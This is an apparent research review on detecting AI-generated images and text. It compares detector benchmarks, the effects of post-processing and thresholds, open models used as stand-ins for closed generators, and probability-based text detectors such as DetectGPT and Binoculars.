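In other words, neither kind could be more than about 1.65 times as common as the other among similar images. This limit only slightly lowered the average AUROC of detectors not trained on REALIS, from 0.826 to 0.809, so these detectors were getting little help from differences in subject matter.

### Exposure does not predict which generators are hard

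When Gushchin and colleagues retrained existing detectors on the REALIS training set, the detectors did about as well, on average, on generators they hadn't trained on as on those they had. In the test set, their average AUROC was 0.865 on familiar generators and 0.853 on unfamiliar ones. In the validation set, it was 0.864 on familiar generators and 0.870 on unfamiliar ones.

The Expert generators were harder to detect, but not because some of them were closed. The average AUROC was 0.754 for the open generators and 0.744 for the closed ones. Google's closed Imagen 4 Ultra was fairly easy to detect, at 0.83. Two open models, Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo, were among the hardest, and Kandinsky 5 had the lowest score, 0.64. Anyone can download Kandinsky 5, run it without limit and inspect its weights, so detector builders have better access to it than to Imagen 4 Ultra.

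Image quality doesn't explain the order either. Automated judges preferred images from HiDream-I1-Full to those from any other open generator, yet its images were comparatively easy to detect. Kandinsky 5 ranked fourth in quality among the seven open Expert generators. Detectability depended far more on the generator than on the image's content. Average AUROC varied by about 0.31 between generators, but by only 0.05 between kinds of content.

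These comparisons don't prove that exposure is useless, because they compare different generators. A direct experiment would train the same detector with and without images from one generator. The averages also include detectors that learned little from retraining and so could not benefit much from exposure. In addition, the training set contains images from generators related to many of the test generators, such as an earlier FLUX model. The continual-learning detectors, by contrast, had started with much older fakes, and they came close to 100% on a new generator after a few hundred samples. Direct exposure probably matters most when a detector's training includes nothing similar.

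### What retraining repaired

Retraining still made a large difference. The table gives AUROC on the open part of the Expert set for five detectors, before and after retraining on REALIS, with the original images and with processed copies.

| Detector | Original images, before | Original images, after | Processed images, before | Processed images, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-based detector by Ojha and colleagues | 0.440 | 0.823 | 0.422 | 0.752 |
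| RINE | 0.547 | 0.851 | 0.443 | 0.634 |
| DRCT | 0.656 | 0.826 | 0.535 | 0.685 |
| SPAI | 0.737 | 0.827 | 0.541 | 0.594 |
| SAFE | 0.469 | 0.628 | 0.489 | 0.555 |

The retrained detectors had never seen images from these generators. They improved because they trained on 19 other open generators, many fairly recent. This supports the view that detectors can catch generators they have never sampled, as long as their builders keep training them on newer models. Results on an old benchmark can also be misleading. Before retraining, RINE's AUROC was 0.973 on GenImage but no better than chance on processed Expert images.

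Some of the improvement may come from the photographs rather than the generators. The photographs in the Expert set come from the same source as those in the training set and passed through similar filters. A retrained detector could therefore gain by learning what REALIS photographs look like, just as RACE did best on photographs from collections in its training data. Results on WildFake, another benchmark, suggest this is a real concern. Retraining lowered the CLIP-based detector's AUROC there from 0.81 to 0.55, and SPAI's from 0.73 to 0.30, far below chance. WildFake includes GANs, which the REALIS training set leaves out, so part of the drop may be due to the detectors losing some of their ability to recognize GAN images.

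### What post-processing takes away

To imitate what happens to images online, Gushchin and colleagues made processed copies of the validation, test and Expert images. Their 35 kinds of post-processing include blur, noise, cropping, colour changes, ordinary and repeated compression, and newer compression methods that use neural networks. Each image went through one to five groups of changes in random order. They then reduced the size of most images and saved all of them as high-quality JPEG files, so that detectors could not tell real images from generated ones by file format alone.

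On the processed Expert images from open generators, the best conventional detector without retraining had an AUROC of 0.550, barely above chance. The best retrained one, Ojha and colleagues' design, reached 0.752. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose vision-language model (a chatbot that accepts images), had no training for the task but reached 0.622, higher than any conventional detector that had not been retrained.

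Even among six strong retrained detectors, the average score fell from 0.87 on the original images to 0.65 on the processed ones. Processing leaves little of the evidence in an image, so it matters less which model made it. The scores dropped most where detection had been easiest, falling from 0.93 to 0.69 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo but only from 0.62 to 0.53 for Kandinsky 5.

This was a severe test. JPEG quality ranged from 45 at the mildest setting to 7 at the harshest, and nearly half of the changes were at one of the two strongest levels. Many uploaded pictures will be degraded less. But in a smaller experiment with vision-language models, average AUROC fell from about 0.84 to 0.71 at the mildest setting of the whole procedure, and only slightly further, to about 0.68, at the strongest.

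Researchers can prepare a detector for post-processing without access to a generator, by processing copies of the photographs and fakes they already have. The retraining covered only common changes such as JPEG compression, blur and noise, so covering a wider range might have helped. The choice of detector also matters. DMID was the best of the retrained detectors on the original Expert images but fell to about 0.63 after processing, while the CLIP-based detector started lower but still scored about 0.76 after processing when all generators counted equally. Compression by neural networks mainly made detectors mistake more real photographs for synthetic ones, and collecting fakes from new generators will not solve that.

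### How much a new threshold could recover

Some of the failures on the Expert set look like threshold problems. With the threshold at 0.5, the retrained detectors caught 69% of the fakes in the ordinary test set but only 45% in the Expert set, while the average false positive rate stayed at 16%. The clearest case is DMID, which had an AUROC of about 0.92 on images from SRPO, a modified version of FLUX.1-dev, but caught only 35% of the fakes.

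A lower threshold would raise that catch rate, but at a price. DMID wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of photographs. In the two-bell-curve approximation used earlier, an AUROC of 0.92 means that the distance d between the centres is about 2.0 standard deviations. If the threshold allows a false positive rate α, the catch rate is

Φ(d − z), where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

At a false-positive rate (α) of 1%, z is 2.33 and the catch rate is about 37%, almost exactly what DMID achieved. The threshold with the best balanced accuracy would catch about 84% of the fakes but wrongly flag 16% of photographs. If one image in a hundred were synthetic, only about 5% of the images flagged at that threshold would be synthetic.

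DMID's threshold was therefore reasonable for someone who needs few false alarms. The detector's weakness is that its scores for photographs and fakes still overlap, which is easy to miss when its AUROC is 0.92.

### Seven commercial detectors and an unreleased model

The published detectors in these tests are mostly academic projects that nobody keeps up to date. Companies that sell detection can retrain more often. Deshmukh and colleagues report that commercial services had a better median result than vision-language models or open-source detectors on the 100 images in VendorBench-100.

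Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, announced in February 2026, tested seven commercial detectors on a much larger collection. One of the five generators was a version of Grok's image model that its developer had not yet released. The paper lists the company, rather than any individuals, as its author. Succinct works on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, and on the study's website it urges people to prove what is real instead of detecting what is fake. This gives the company an interest in showing that detectors fail, so the successes in its data are more convincing than the failures.

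Succinct Labs took 1,563 authentic images in eight categories and had each generator make a counterpart to every image. In four categories, such as food and news pictures, the generators worked from written descriptions. In the other four, they edited the authentic image, for example by adding damage to a car or doubling the prices on a receipt.

On average, the detectors caught 55% of the images from the unreleased Grok, 54% from Google's Gemini image model, which was already public, and 78% from the open model Qwen. Differences between detectors were much larger. TruthScan caught 95% of the synthetic images, AI or Not 94% and Resemble 81%, while the other four caught between 36% and 49%. All seven were tested on the same generators, so the choice of detector mattered more than whether a model was public.

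The weaker products failed for more than one reason. Reality Defender caught 48% of the synthetic food pictures with no false alarms and had an AUROC of 0.89, so it would have caught more with a lower threshold. On receipts it caught 4% and its AUROC was 0.50, so changing the threshold would not have helped. Receipts were among the edited images, which keep much of the original photograph. Winston AI caught 86% of the food pictures and almost none of the receipts. This kind of failure depends more on the task than on any particular generator. Ordinary changes made to images after generation also sharply reduced the catch rates of the three best detectors, in line with the REALIS results.

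TruthScan's results show that a detector can work before a generator reaches the public, but not that it can work without samples from that generator. Detection companies may have access to a model before its release. Reality Defender, in an article about an earlier Grok model, said that its partnerships gave it some generators early. A vendor could also have trained on older Grok models, which were public, or relied on artifacts that many generators share. Any of these would produce the same results. Early access does not guarantee success, since Reality Defender was one of the weaker detectors in the test.

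### How much of the failure access could repair

The REALIS figures allow a rough estimate of how much access would help. The retrained detectors averaged an AUROC of about 0.86 on generators they had trained on and about 0.75 on the Expert generators. If training on samples from the Expert generators closed the whole gap, AUROC would rise by about 0.11. Post-processing lowered the AUROC of the stronger group of retrained detectors by 0.22, or twice as much. The gain from access would be smaller if some of the gap comes from the selection of difficult images for the Expert set.

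The benefit of access could be greater for a detector that learns well, and detection of Kandinsky 5 has a lot of room to improve, with an average AUROC of 0.64. But samples taken directly from the generator help detect pictures from social media only if the detector's builders also put those samples through realistic processing.

The value of access therefore depends on whether the detector will check original files or degraded copies. When a generator with unfamiliar artifacts appears, a company that checks original files, such as photographs that customers upload with insurance claims, can gain a great deal from new samples from that generator. For a fact-checker with a screenshot of a repost, a detector trained on heavily processed images from many open generators is likely to be more useful than one trained on clean images from the generator that made the picture.

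## Whether open models can stand in for closed image generators

Outsiders can't download a closed generator's weights, but hundreds of open generators are available. Besides collecting images from an open generator, detector builders can run one part of the model on its own, run the whole model backwards, or retrain it to make fakes that are harder to detect. This work helps against a closed generator only if the two models leave similar artifacts. AEROBLADE detected Midjourney images using autoencoders from open models, which suggests that some open and closed generators do leave similar artifacts.

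### Why generators may end alike

Most modern image generators have several parts that run in sequence. The early parts compose the picture in an internal form, and the last part turns it into pixels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, call this last part the final component. Every image passes through it, whatever the prompt, so any artifacts it adds should appear in all of the generator's output.

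Developers have practical reasons to choose similar final components. Composing an image in compressed form saves a lot of computation, and many developers publish the component that expands the image as a separate download. Liu and colleagues sorted 21 generators into four groups, mostly by reading their source code.

| Final component | What it turns into pixels | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
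| VAE decoder | A small grid of continuous numbers | Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX.1-dev, HiDream-I1 |
| VQ de-tokenizer | A list of entries from a fixed codebook | Emu3, Janus-Pro, Infinity |
| Diffusion denoiser | A noisy or low-resolution picture | DALL-E 2, GLIDE, PixelFlow |
| Single-stage generator | Random noise, in one pass | GigaGAN, JetFormer |

The VAE decoder is the half of a latent diffusion model's autoencoder that expands the compressed representation into an image. Closed generators are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues grouped DALL-E 3 with the denoisers, although they found no source code or detailed documentation for it. They could not classify Firefly or Midjourney.

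### Photographs that carry a generator's traces

If a generator's final component, the decoder, leaves the artifacts, copies of photographs made with it should be enough to train a detector, as they were for DDA and for Pandey's classifier. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, passed 179,257 photographs through the autoencoder of the original latent diffusion model. The copies have the same subjects, size and shape as the originals, so a detector can learn little from them except the decoder's traces.

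An earlier detector, by Corvi and colleagues, was trained on the same collections of photographs, but its fakes were complete images from the generator, all 256 pixels square. Many of the photographs were larger, so resizing during training shrank parts of them but only enlarged the fakes. The detector therefore learned to associate signs of shrinking with real photographs. When Sundara Rajan and colleagues gradually shrank some Stable Diffusion images, its scores for them dropped almost at once, while the scores from the detector trained on copies declined much more slowly.

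The detector trained on copies caught 98.5% of 3,000 Midjourney images, and a variant trained with each photograph always paired with its copy caught 99.4%. Both wrongly flagged fewer than 0.3% of photographs. After random compression, resizing, blur and colour changes, they caught 71% and 72% of the Midjourney images, compared with 50% for the detector by Corvi and colleagues. Training with one open model's autoencoder was therefore enough to catch nearly all unprocessed images from this closed generator, but the detectors missed more than a quarter of the processed ones.

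Sundara Rajan and colleagues also trained detectors without any photographs. They took 100,000 abstract images drawn by short graphics programs and passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder. These detectors caught 96% to 99% of unprocessed Midjourney images, but wrongly flagged 15% to 17% of photographs. A detector can evidently learn a decoder's traces from abstract images, but it needs photographs to learn not to flag them.

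The method largely failed on FLUX.1-dev. Its two main versions detected 10% and 26% of 1,950 images, using a threshold that had worked well for the other generators. Sundara Rajan and colleagues attribute this to FLUX's autoencoder, which stores 16 numbers for each position in the compressed picture, while most versions of Stable Diffusion store four.

### Training on three kinds of component

Liu and colleagues extended the idea beyond autoencoders. They made separate sets of copies of photographs using Stable Diffusion 2.1's decoder, Janus-Pro's de-tokenizer and PixelFlow's denoiser. For the de-tokenizer, they converted each photograph into codebook entries. For the denoiser, they added noise to each photograph and had the model remove it. They trained a separate detector on each set of copies by adding one layer to DINOv3, the general-purpose vision network, and adjusting all its parameters.

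Liu and colleagues trained a fourth detector on only 300 copies and 300 photographs. They used DINOv3 features to select 100 copies from each component, so that most of the others had features close to those of a selected copy. The table gives accuracy in percent on three closed generators and on HiDream-I1, an open model from 2025. Half of the images in each test were photographs.

| Source of the copies | DALL-E 3 | Firefly | Midjourney 5 | HiDream-I1 |
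| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 decoder | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Janus-Pro de-tokenizer | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.2 |
| PixelFlow denoiser | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 89.0 |
| 300 copies from all three | 99.2 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 96.8 |

The detector trained on 300 copies averaged 98.8% accuracy over 22 test sets. On the sets with images from Reddit, Facebook and Twitter, its accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.3%, so it also worked on images that did not come directly from a generator.

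A close match between components seems to matter less than the theory suggests. The detector trained on Janus-Pro copies did as well on Stable Diffusion images as the one trained on Stable Diffusion copies. Liu and colleagues also trained a detector on copies from HiDream-I1's own decoder. It was 90.5% accurate on HiDream-I1 images, compared with 99.2% for the detector trained on copies from Stable Diffusion's decoder. Its average precision was 99%, so a badly placed threshold probably accounts for most of the difference, but using the target's own decoder still brought no advantage. The traces may be common to many networks that expand a compressed picture, or DINOv3 may be learning something more general about photographs.

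The two teams disagree on whether a detector should see each photograph together with its copy. Pairing helped Sundara Rajan and colleagues on most tests, but it lowered Liu and colleagues' average accuracy from 99.2% to 97.2%. Liu and colleagues argue that a photograph and its copy push the detector's parameters in similar directions, which makes training noisier. The algebra points the other way. If p is the detector's estimate that an image is authentic and f is the corresponding logit, a photograph x and its copy x′ contribute the updates

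(1 − p(x)) ∇f(x) and −p(x′) ∇f(x′)

For nearly identical images these point in almost opposite directions, so pairing should make training less noisy. The drop in accuracy needs another explanation.

### Conflicting results on FLUX

Liu and colleagues' detector based on Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 99.2% accurate on a test with FLUX.1-dev images. Sundara Rajan and colleagues had caught at most 26% of images from that generator. The newer detector's much stronger vision network may explain part of the gap. The test was probably also easier, because for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, Liu and colleagues took their photographs from PASCAL VOC, an old collection, and prompted the generators with unrelated descriptions.

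They argue that this mismatch does not affect the evaluation, but the results for older detectors in their main comparison suggest that it does. NPR, which looks for traces of upsampling, was 90% accurate on FLUX.1-dev and 88% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but between 43% and 53% on all ten of the other named open and closed generators. AIDE, another older detector, was 98.5% and 96.5% accurate on the same two models, but at most 63% on the other ten. Both detectors failed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they are unlikely to be unusually good at recognising much newer models. They probably picked up some other difference between the PASCAL VOC photographs and the fakes, such as compression.

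The HiDream-I1 result is better evidence that a stand-in can work on a recent model. The test used the same photographs as the DALL-E 3 and Midjourney tests, and NPR and AIDE both scored below 50% on it.

### Running Stable Diffusion backwards

A stand-in can also take part in each check. Cazenavette, Sud and colleagues (2024), in *FakeInversion*, built a detector that runs Stable Diffusion backwards on every suspect image. One model writes a caption for the image, and CLIP turns the caption into a vector c. Stable Diffusion's encoder E compresses the image x, the forward process F turns the result into a noise map, and the reverse process R removes the noise again to rebuild a compressed picture:

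z_noise = F(E(x), c), z_rebuilt = R(z_noise, c)

The decoder D turns both into pictures, and an ordinary classifier h judges all three together:

logit = h(x, D(z_noise), D(z_rebuilt))

DIRE used only the difference between the original and its reconstruction. Cazenavette and colleagues also keep the noise map, because the original, the reconstruction and the noise map together allow a rough estimate of how probable the image is under Stable Diffusion. They expect other diffusion models to have similar errors in how they represent real images. If so, an image from DALL-E 3 should be somewhat probable under Stable Diffusion, unlike a photograph.

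Their test was stricter than most. For each fake, they used reverse image search to find a real picture with a similar subject and style, published before 2021. They then reduced every image to 256 pixels on its shorter side and saved it without compression. With the threshold set to catch 80% of DALL-E 3 images, a version of Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector flagged 36% of ordinary web images as fake, but 80% of the matched real pictures.

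The table gives the AUROC on four closed generators for a classifier given only the original image and for the full method. Both were trained on Stable Diffusion fakes.

| Generator | Original image only | With inversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.676 | 0.759 |
| Midjourney | 0.530 | 0.664 |
| Imagen | 0.729 | 0.807 |

Inversion raised AUROC by 0.08 to 0.16 for every generator, so Stable Diffusion's weights carry information about closed models. The detector is still too weak to use, because an AUROC of 0.76 means catching about 26% of fakes at a 5% false positive rate in the two-bell-curve approximation. The choice of training fakes had no consistent effect. When Cazenavette and colleagues trained the same detector on ProGAN images, it did better on DALL-E 2 and Midjourney but worse on DALL-E 3 and Imagen.

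These scores are far below the near-perfect results that detectors trained on copies achieved on Midjourney and DALL-E 3. Shrinking the images removes much of the fine detail that holds a decoder's traces, and because the pictures look alike, detectors can't rely on subject or style. Nobody has run the newer detectors through the same test, so it is unclear how much of their lead would remain.

The stand-in can also be a model that enhances existing images instead of generating them from text. In *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?*, Uddin, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) pass each image through five open models that sharpen, brighten, denoise or restore pictures, and train a detector on how the image's features change. The detector averaged 95.7% accuracy on 19 generators. However, one of these generators supplied the fake images used in training, and the rest are old models that include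 no current closed generator.

### Using a detector's mistakes to train it

Weights also allow builders to search for images that a detector gets wrong. PROBE, the method in *Where Detectors Fail*, does this by adjusting an open generator until its output fools the detector. It leaves the generator's original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. Let G be the original generator, G′ the adjusted one, z the starting noise, c the prompt and p the detector's estimate that an image is fake. Training minimises the average of

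−log(1 − p(G′(z, c))) + λ ‖γ(G′(z, c)) − γ(G(z, c))‖²

The first term falls as the detector becomes more confident that the image is authentic. The second uses features γ from an image-recognition network to compare the image with what the original generator would have made from the same noise and prompt. This term keeps the adjusted generator from fooling the detector with pictures that no longer look real.

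The adjusted generator produces 20,000 images during this process. The detector then trains on them, on an equal number of photographs with the same captions, and on its original data. PROBE raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 63.5% to 78.1% for a detector based on ResNet-50, and from 87.4% to 93.9% for one based on DINOv2. PROBE adjusted two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1.

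Its effect on closed generators was less even. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over fakes and photographs.

| Detector | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Firefly | Midjourney 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 49.0 | 65.2 |
| ResNet-50 with PROBE | 48.3 | 90.2 | 46.9 | 93.2 |
| DINOv2 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| DINOv2 with PROBE | 94.6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Searching Stable Diffusion 1.4 for difficult images brought the smaller network close to perfect accuracy on DALL-E 3 and Midjourney but did not improve its accuracy on DALL-E 2 or Firefly. Epstein and colleagues had also found Firefly unlike earlier generators. FLUX remained difficult even for the larger network, whose accuracy rose from 49% to only 67%.

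In a comparison on five benchmarks, about five points of the ResNet-50 detector's gain depended on having the generator's weights. The detector started at 62.9%. Adding ordinary Stable Diffusion images made from the same prompts raised this to 67.5%. Altering the pixels of those images to fool the detector raised it to 70.6%, and PROBE raised it to 76.0%. Altering pixels requires the detector's parameters but only query access to the generator, whereas PROBE needs the generator's weights. An API returns an image without showing how a small change to the generator would alter it, and the paper leaves a version of PROBE for such black-box generators to future work.

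All these gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on all the test datasets after each pass through the training data. A defender facing a new closed generator could not do that without labelled samples from it.

Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the search with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer open generator with a different architecture, lowered the average over seven benchmarks from 78.1% to 76.2%. Dividing the same number of images among three generators raised the average to 80.2%, so detector builders who want a stand-in would do better to use several generators.

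### Same autoencoder, different results

Sharing a final component does not seem to make generators equally easy to detect. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo both use FLUX's autoencoder, but Gushchin and colleagues found that detectors trained on the REALIS dataset had a lower average AUROC on both than on FLUX.1-dev.

The comparison used a single pool of photographs, so the difference must come from the fakes. A detector that recognises one model's images may therefore do worse on images from another model, even when the two share an autoencoder. The training data also favoured FLUX.1-dev, because the 19 training generators included FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, which is from the same family.

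The cause is harder to identify. The three models differ in their training data and their transformers, the networks that compose the compressed picture. Z-Image-Turbo also works in fewer steps. The images were selected differently too. Those from FLUX.1-dev are in the ordinary test set, while those from the other two models are in the Expert set, for which Gushchin and colleagues kept only fakes that closely resembled photographs in content and scored highly for quality. On average, those filters lowered the AUROC of detectors not trained on REALIS by only about 0.02, but the effect for a particular generator's images could be larger.

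Before dividing up the images, Gushchin and colleagues also discarded any that an autoencoder reproduced unusually well. This filter removed two thirds of one generator's images and up to 35% of the others'. It may have removed many of the fakes with the clearest autoencoder traces, and more from some generators than from others.

Comparing two models within the Expert set avoids the difference in selection between sets. The average AUROC for detecting images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the original. Changing how a model generates images can apparently make them easier or harder to detect.

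None of these comparisons tests a stand-in directly, because the detectors trained on REALIS learned from complete generated images. A direct test would train a detector on photographs copied through FLUX's autoencoder, then run it on images that all three models made from the same prompts, with no further selection. If the detector caught FLUX.1-dev's images but missed Kandinsky 5's, the transformer would be the likely cause of the difference.

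### Knowing when a stand-in has stopped working

An open model is most likely to work as a stand-in when it expands its pictures much as the closed generator does and the files have had little processing. The closed generators named in these experiments are DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, Firefly, Imagen and Midjourney, in versions from 2024 or earlier. There is less evidence for newer versions and generators. DDA nearly matched RACE on average over benchmarks that include recent closed generators, but it fell well behind on QwenImageBench.

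A company can replace its autoencoder without telling anyone, and a defender who tracks only false alarms will not notice. Sundara Rajan and colleagues' first detector, for example, wrongly flagged fewer than one photograph in a thousand but missed 90% of FLUX.1-dev images. A drop in the number of flagged images would not prove that the autoencoder had changed, because fewer fakes might be circulating.

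The reliable check is to request new images from the closed generator at regular intervals and count how many the detector misses. Fifty images are enough to reveal a large drop in the catch rate. If the detector still catches 98%, the chance of more than five misses is about one in 2,000. If it now catches only 70%, the chance of five or fewer misses is below one in 1,000. The defender should also test compressed and resized copies against their own baseline, because a detector may do much worse on them even when the open model is a good stand-in.

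If the misses increase, the next step is to compare the new images' scores with those of photographs. If the fakes still rank higher, a new threshold may be enough. If they don't, the defender can copy photographs with several other open components, train a detector on each set of copies, and test the detectors on the new images. This takes little data. Sundara Rajan and colleagues caught 83% of fakes at a 5% false positive rate after training on 1,000 photographs and their copies. If none of the detectors works, the defender has to train on images from the closed generator itself.

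## Whether detecting AI text requires the model that wrote it

Researchers can test how much access to the generator matters more directly with text than with images, because some text detectors rely on token probabilities. They can run the same detector with probabilities from the model that wrote a passage, then with those from another model, and compare the results.

### How DetectGPT works

The simplest of these detectors adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities in a passage. Language models tend to generate likely tokens, so their text usually has a higher total than human text of the same length. But the total also depends on the subject, so a person's routine report can be more predictable than a model's surreal short story.

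*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) detects AI text by comparing each passage with reworded versions of itself. The method assumes that a passage written by a model sits near a local peak in that model's probabilities, so almost any small change makes it less probable. People don't choose their words by the model's probabilities, so rewording a human passage may raise or lower its probability.

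To check a passage x, DetectGPT first gets its log probability from the suspected model p. Another model, T5, then makes about 100 altered copies. For each copy it blanks out two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, and fills the gaps with words of its own. The suspected model scores every copy, and DetectGPT computes

score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ is the average log probability of the copies and σ is their standard deviation. It flags the passage if the score is above a threshold.

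Suppose a model assigns a log probability of −240 to a passage it wrote, and −247, −249, −252, −252 and −255 to five copies. The copies average −251 with a standard deviation of about 3.1. The score is the difference of 11 divided by the standard deviation, or about 3.6. A human passage might also have a log probability of −240, with copies at −236, −239, −242, −243 and −245. These average −241 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the score is only 0.3. The scores differ even though the passages are equally probable, because only the first passage is at a peak, where every copy is less probable than the original.

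Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT on news articles that an open model with 20 billion parameters had completed from their opening words. Its AUROC was 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. DetectGPT also worked about as well in German as in English. Classifiers that OpenAI had trained on text from GPT-2, an early language model, matched it on English news but failed completely on German.

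DetectGPT can work without the model's weights, as long as someone will run the model on text the defender chooses and return the probabilities. In 2023 the API for OpenAI's GPT-3 offered this, but ChatGPT did not. On GPT-3 and another large commercial model, DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.83, hardly better than the 0.82 of the stronger OpenAI classifier.

### When another model does the scoring

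DetectGPT was less accurate when Mitchell and colleagues took the probabilities from a model that had not written the passage. It was also slow because the scoring model had to process every altered copy of the passage separately.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) improved on both points. Its detector leaves the passage unchanged and compares each token with the others the model could have chosen after the same preceding words. A single run of the model gives the probabilities of all these alternatives. The score has the same form as before, except that μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over passages assembled from such alternatives. Machine text typically scores around 3 and human text around 0. The method is about 340 times faster than DetectGPT.

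Bao and colleagues scored passages with GPT-Neo, an open 2.7-billion-parameter model from 2021, to imitate a defender without access to the model that wrote them. They used a second open model, GPT-J, to generate the alternative tokens for Fast-DetectGPT. The table gives AUROC for text from three other models, averaged over news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories.

| Model that wrote the text | DetectGPT, same model scoring | DetectGPT, stand-in scoring | Fast-DetectGPT, same model scoring | Fast-DetectGPT, stand-in scoring |
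| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.992 | 0.852 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| OPT-2.7 | 0.976 | 0.839 | 0.991 | 0.957 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.894 | 0.840 | 0.975 | 0.940 |

When a stand-in replaces the model that wrote the text, DetectGPT's average performance score falls by about 0.11 and Fast-DetectGPT's by about 0.03. Fast-DetectGPT with a stand-in does about as well as DetectGPT with the model that wrote the text, so its better use of the probabilities made up for taking them from a different model.

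Detection with stand-in models also worked on text from closed models. Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.96 on text from ChatGPT and 0.91 on text from GPT-4, both slightly higher than the scores of the commercial detector GPTZero. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 87% of ChatGPT's stories.

### Comparing two open models

Any detection method that relies on word probabilities has trouble when it can't see the prompt. A model asked to write about a capybara astrophysicist will use words that seem improbable without that prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) address this in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* by using a second model to estimate how surprising the text should be.

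Their detector, Binoculars, uses two versions of an open model called Falcon. Let q be the probabilities from the version that follows instructions and p those from the basic version. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the score is

B = Σᵢ log qᵢ(xᵢ) / Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)

where v runs over every token that could appear at position i. The numerator measures how much the actual text surprises q. The denominator measures how much q would be surprised, on average, by tokens that p would choose in the same places. If a person wrote the text, the actual words should be more surprising than a second model's choices, which gives a higher ratio.

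GPT-4's paragraph about the capybara had an average surprise of 2.20 per token, well above the usual level for both human and machine text. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. Binoculars labels anything below 0.901 as machine-written, so it classified the paragraph correctly.

The detector Binoculars caught more than 90% of news, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without training on any ChatGPT output. Hans and colleagues suspect that this works because language models have nearly identical components and are trained on much of the same web text. However, Binoculars wrongly flags human text that language models have memorised, such as the US Constitution, and misses much of the machine text in languages that Falcon handles poorly.

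Results on more recent text are worse. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, a 2026 study, measured how often two open detectors recognised English text that involved AI, using several sources unlike their usual test data. Depending on the source, Binoculars caught 36% to 73% of this text, while an open version of the trained detector Pangram caught 66% to 100%. Both detectors were tested on text with any AI involvement, which is harder to detect than text that a model wrote alone.

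A detector that uses token probabilities from a stand-in model can benefit from training on samples from the model that wrote the text. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a method that learned how to weigh token probabilities by training on 480 human passages and their machine-written counterparts. On text from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, its AUROC was between 0.978 and 0.996, whichever of five models supplied the probabilities.

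### What missing token probabilities cost

Even a drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.96 matters a great deal where false alarms do serious harm. Under the two-bell-curve approximation, Fast-DetectGPT's averages in the table imply that it catches about 80% of machine text when it uses the model that wrote the text and 56% when it uses a stand-in, both at a 1% false positive rate. The same approximation predicts 85% for ChatGPT's stories, close to the 87% that Bao and colleagues measured.

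This estimate is fair when the defender knows which model to suspect, as a company does when it checks text for its own model's writing. A teacher or editor usually doesn't know, and would have to send each passage to every provider. Mitchell and colleagues point out that providers charge for such queries. The defender also wouldn't have the prompt, and without it even the right model's probabilities can be misleading.

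Some APIs return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. After the word "President", for example, a model might give "Joe" 37%, "Biden" 24% and "Donald" 11%, which leaves 28% for all other tokens. Fast-DetectGPT needs the whole distribution to calculate μ and σ. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates how the missing probability is spread over the other tokens, so a defender can still use a closed model for scoring.

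Providers could restore most of what defenders have lost without releasing a model's weights. Bao and colleagues suggest that companies such as OpenAI return the Fast-DetectGPT score through their APIs, which would add little to the cost of running the model.

### Classifiers that need only samples

Trained text classifiers work like the image classifiers described earlier, so their builders need samples of machine writing but no token probabilities.

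*Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that a RoBERTa classifier trained only on ChatGPT's answers to questions had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on answers from five open models that were not in its training data. Changing the kind of text lowered performance much more than changing the model. Another classifier with the same training had an AUROC of between 0.50 and 0.61 on a different collection of questions and answers, whichever model had written the answers.

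Some newer models are harder to detect without samples of their writing. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) compared detectors trained on essays from different OpenAI models. Detectors trained on earlier models generally had difficulty identifying essays from GPT-5 and o4-mini, but a detector trained on either of these two did well on the other. A detector trained on essays from all the models identified each model's essays very well.

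How hard a model's text is to detect also depends on the classifier. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers, trained on different datasets, on text from models that neither had seen. One missed 23% of text from GPT-5.2 and 0.4% from Gemini 3 Pro, while the other missed 3% and 18%, respectively. Neither of these closed models was hard for both classifiers to detect, and each classifier seems to have learned writing habits that only some models share.

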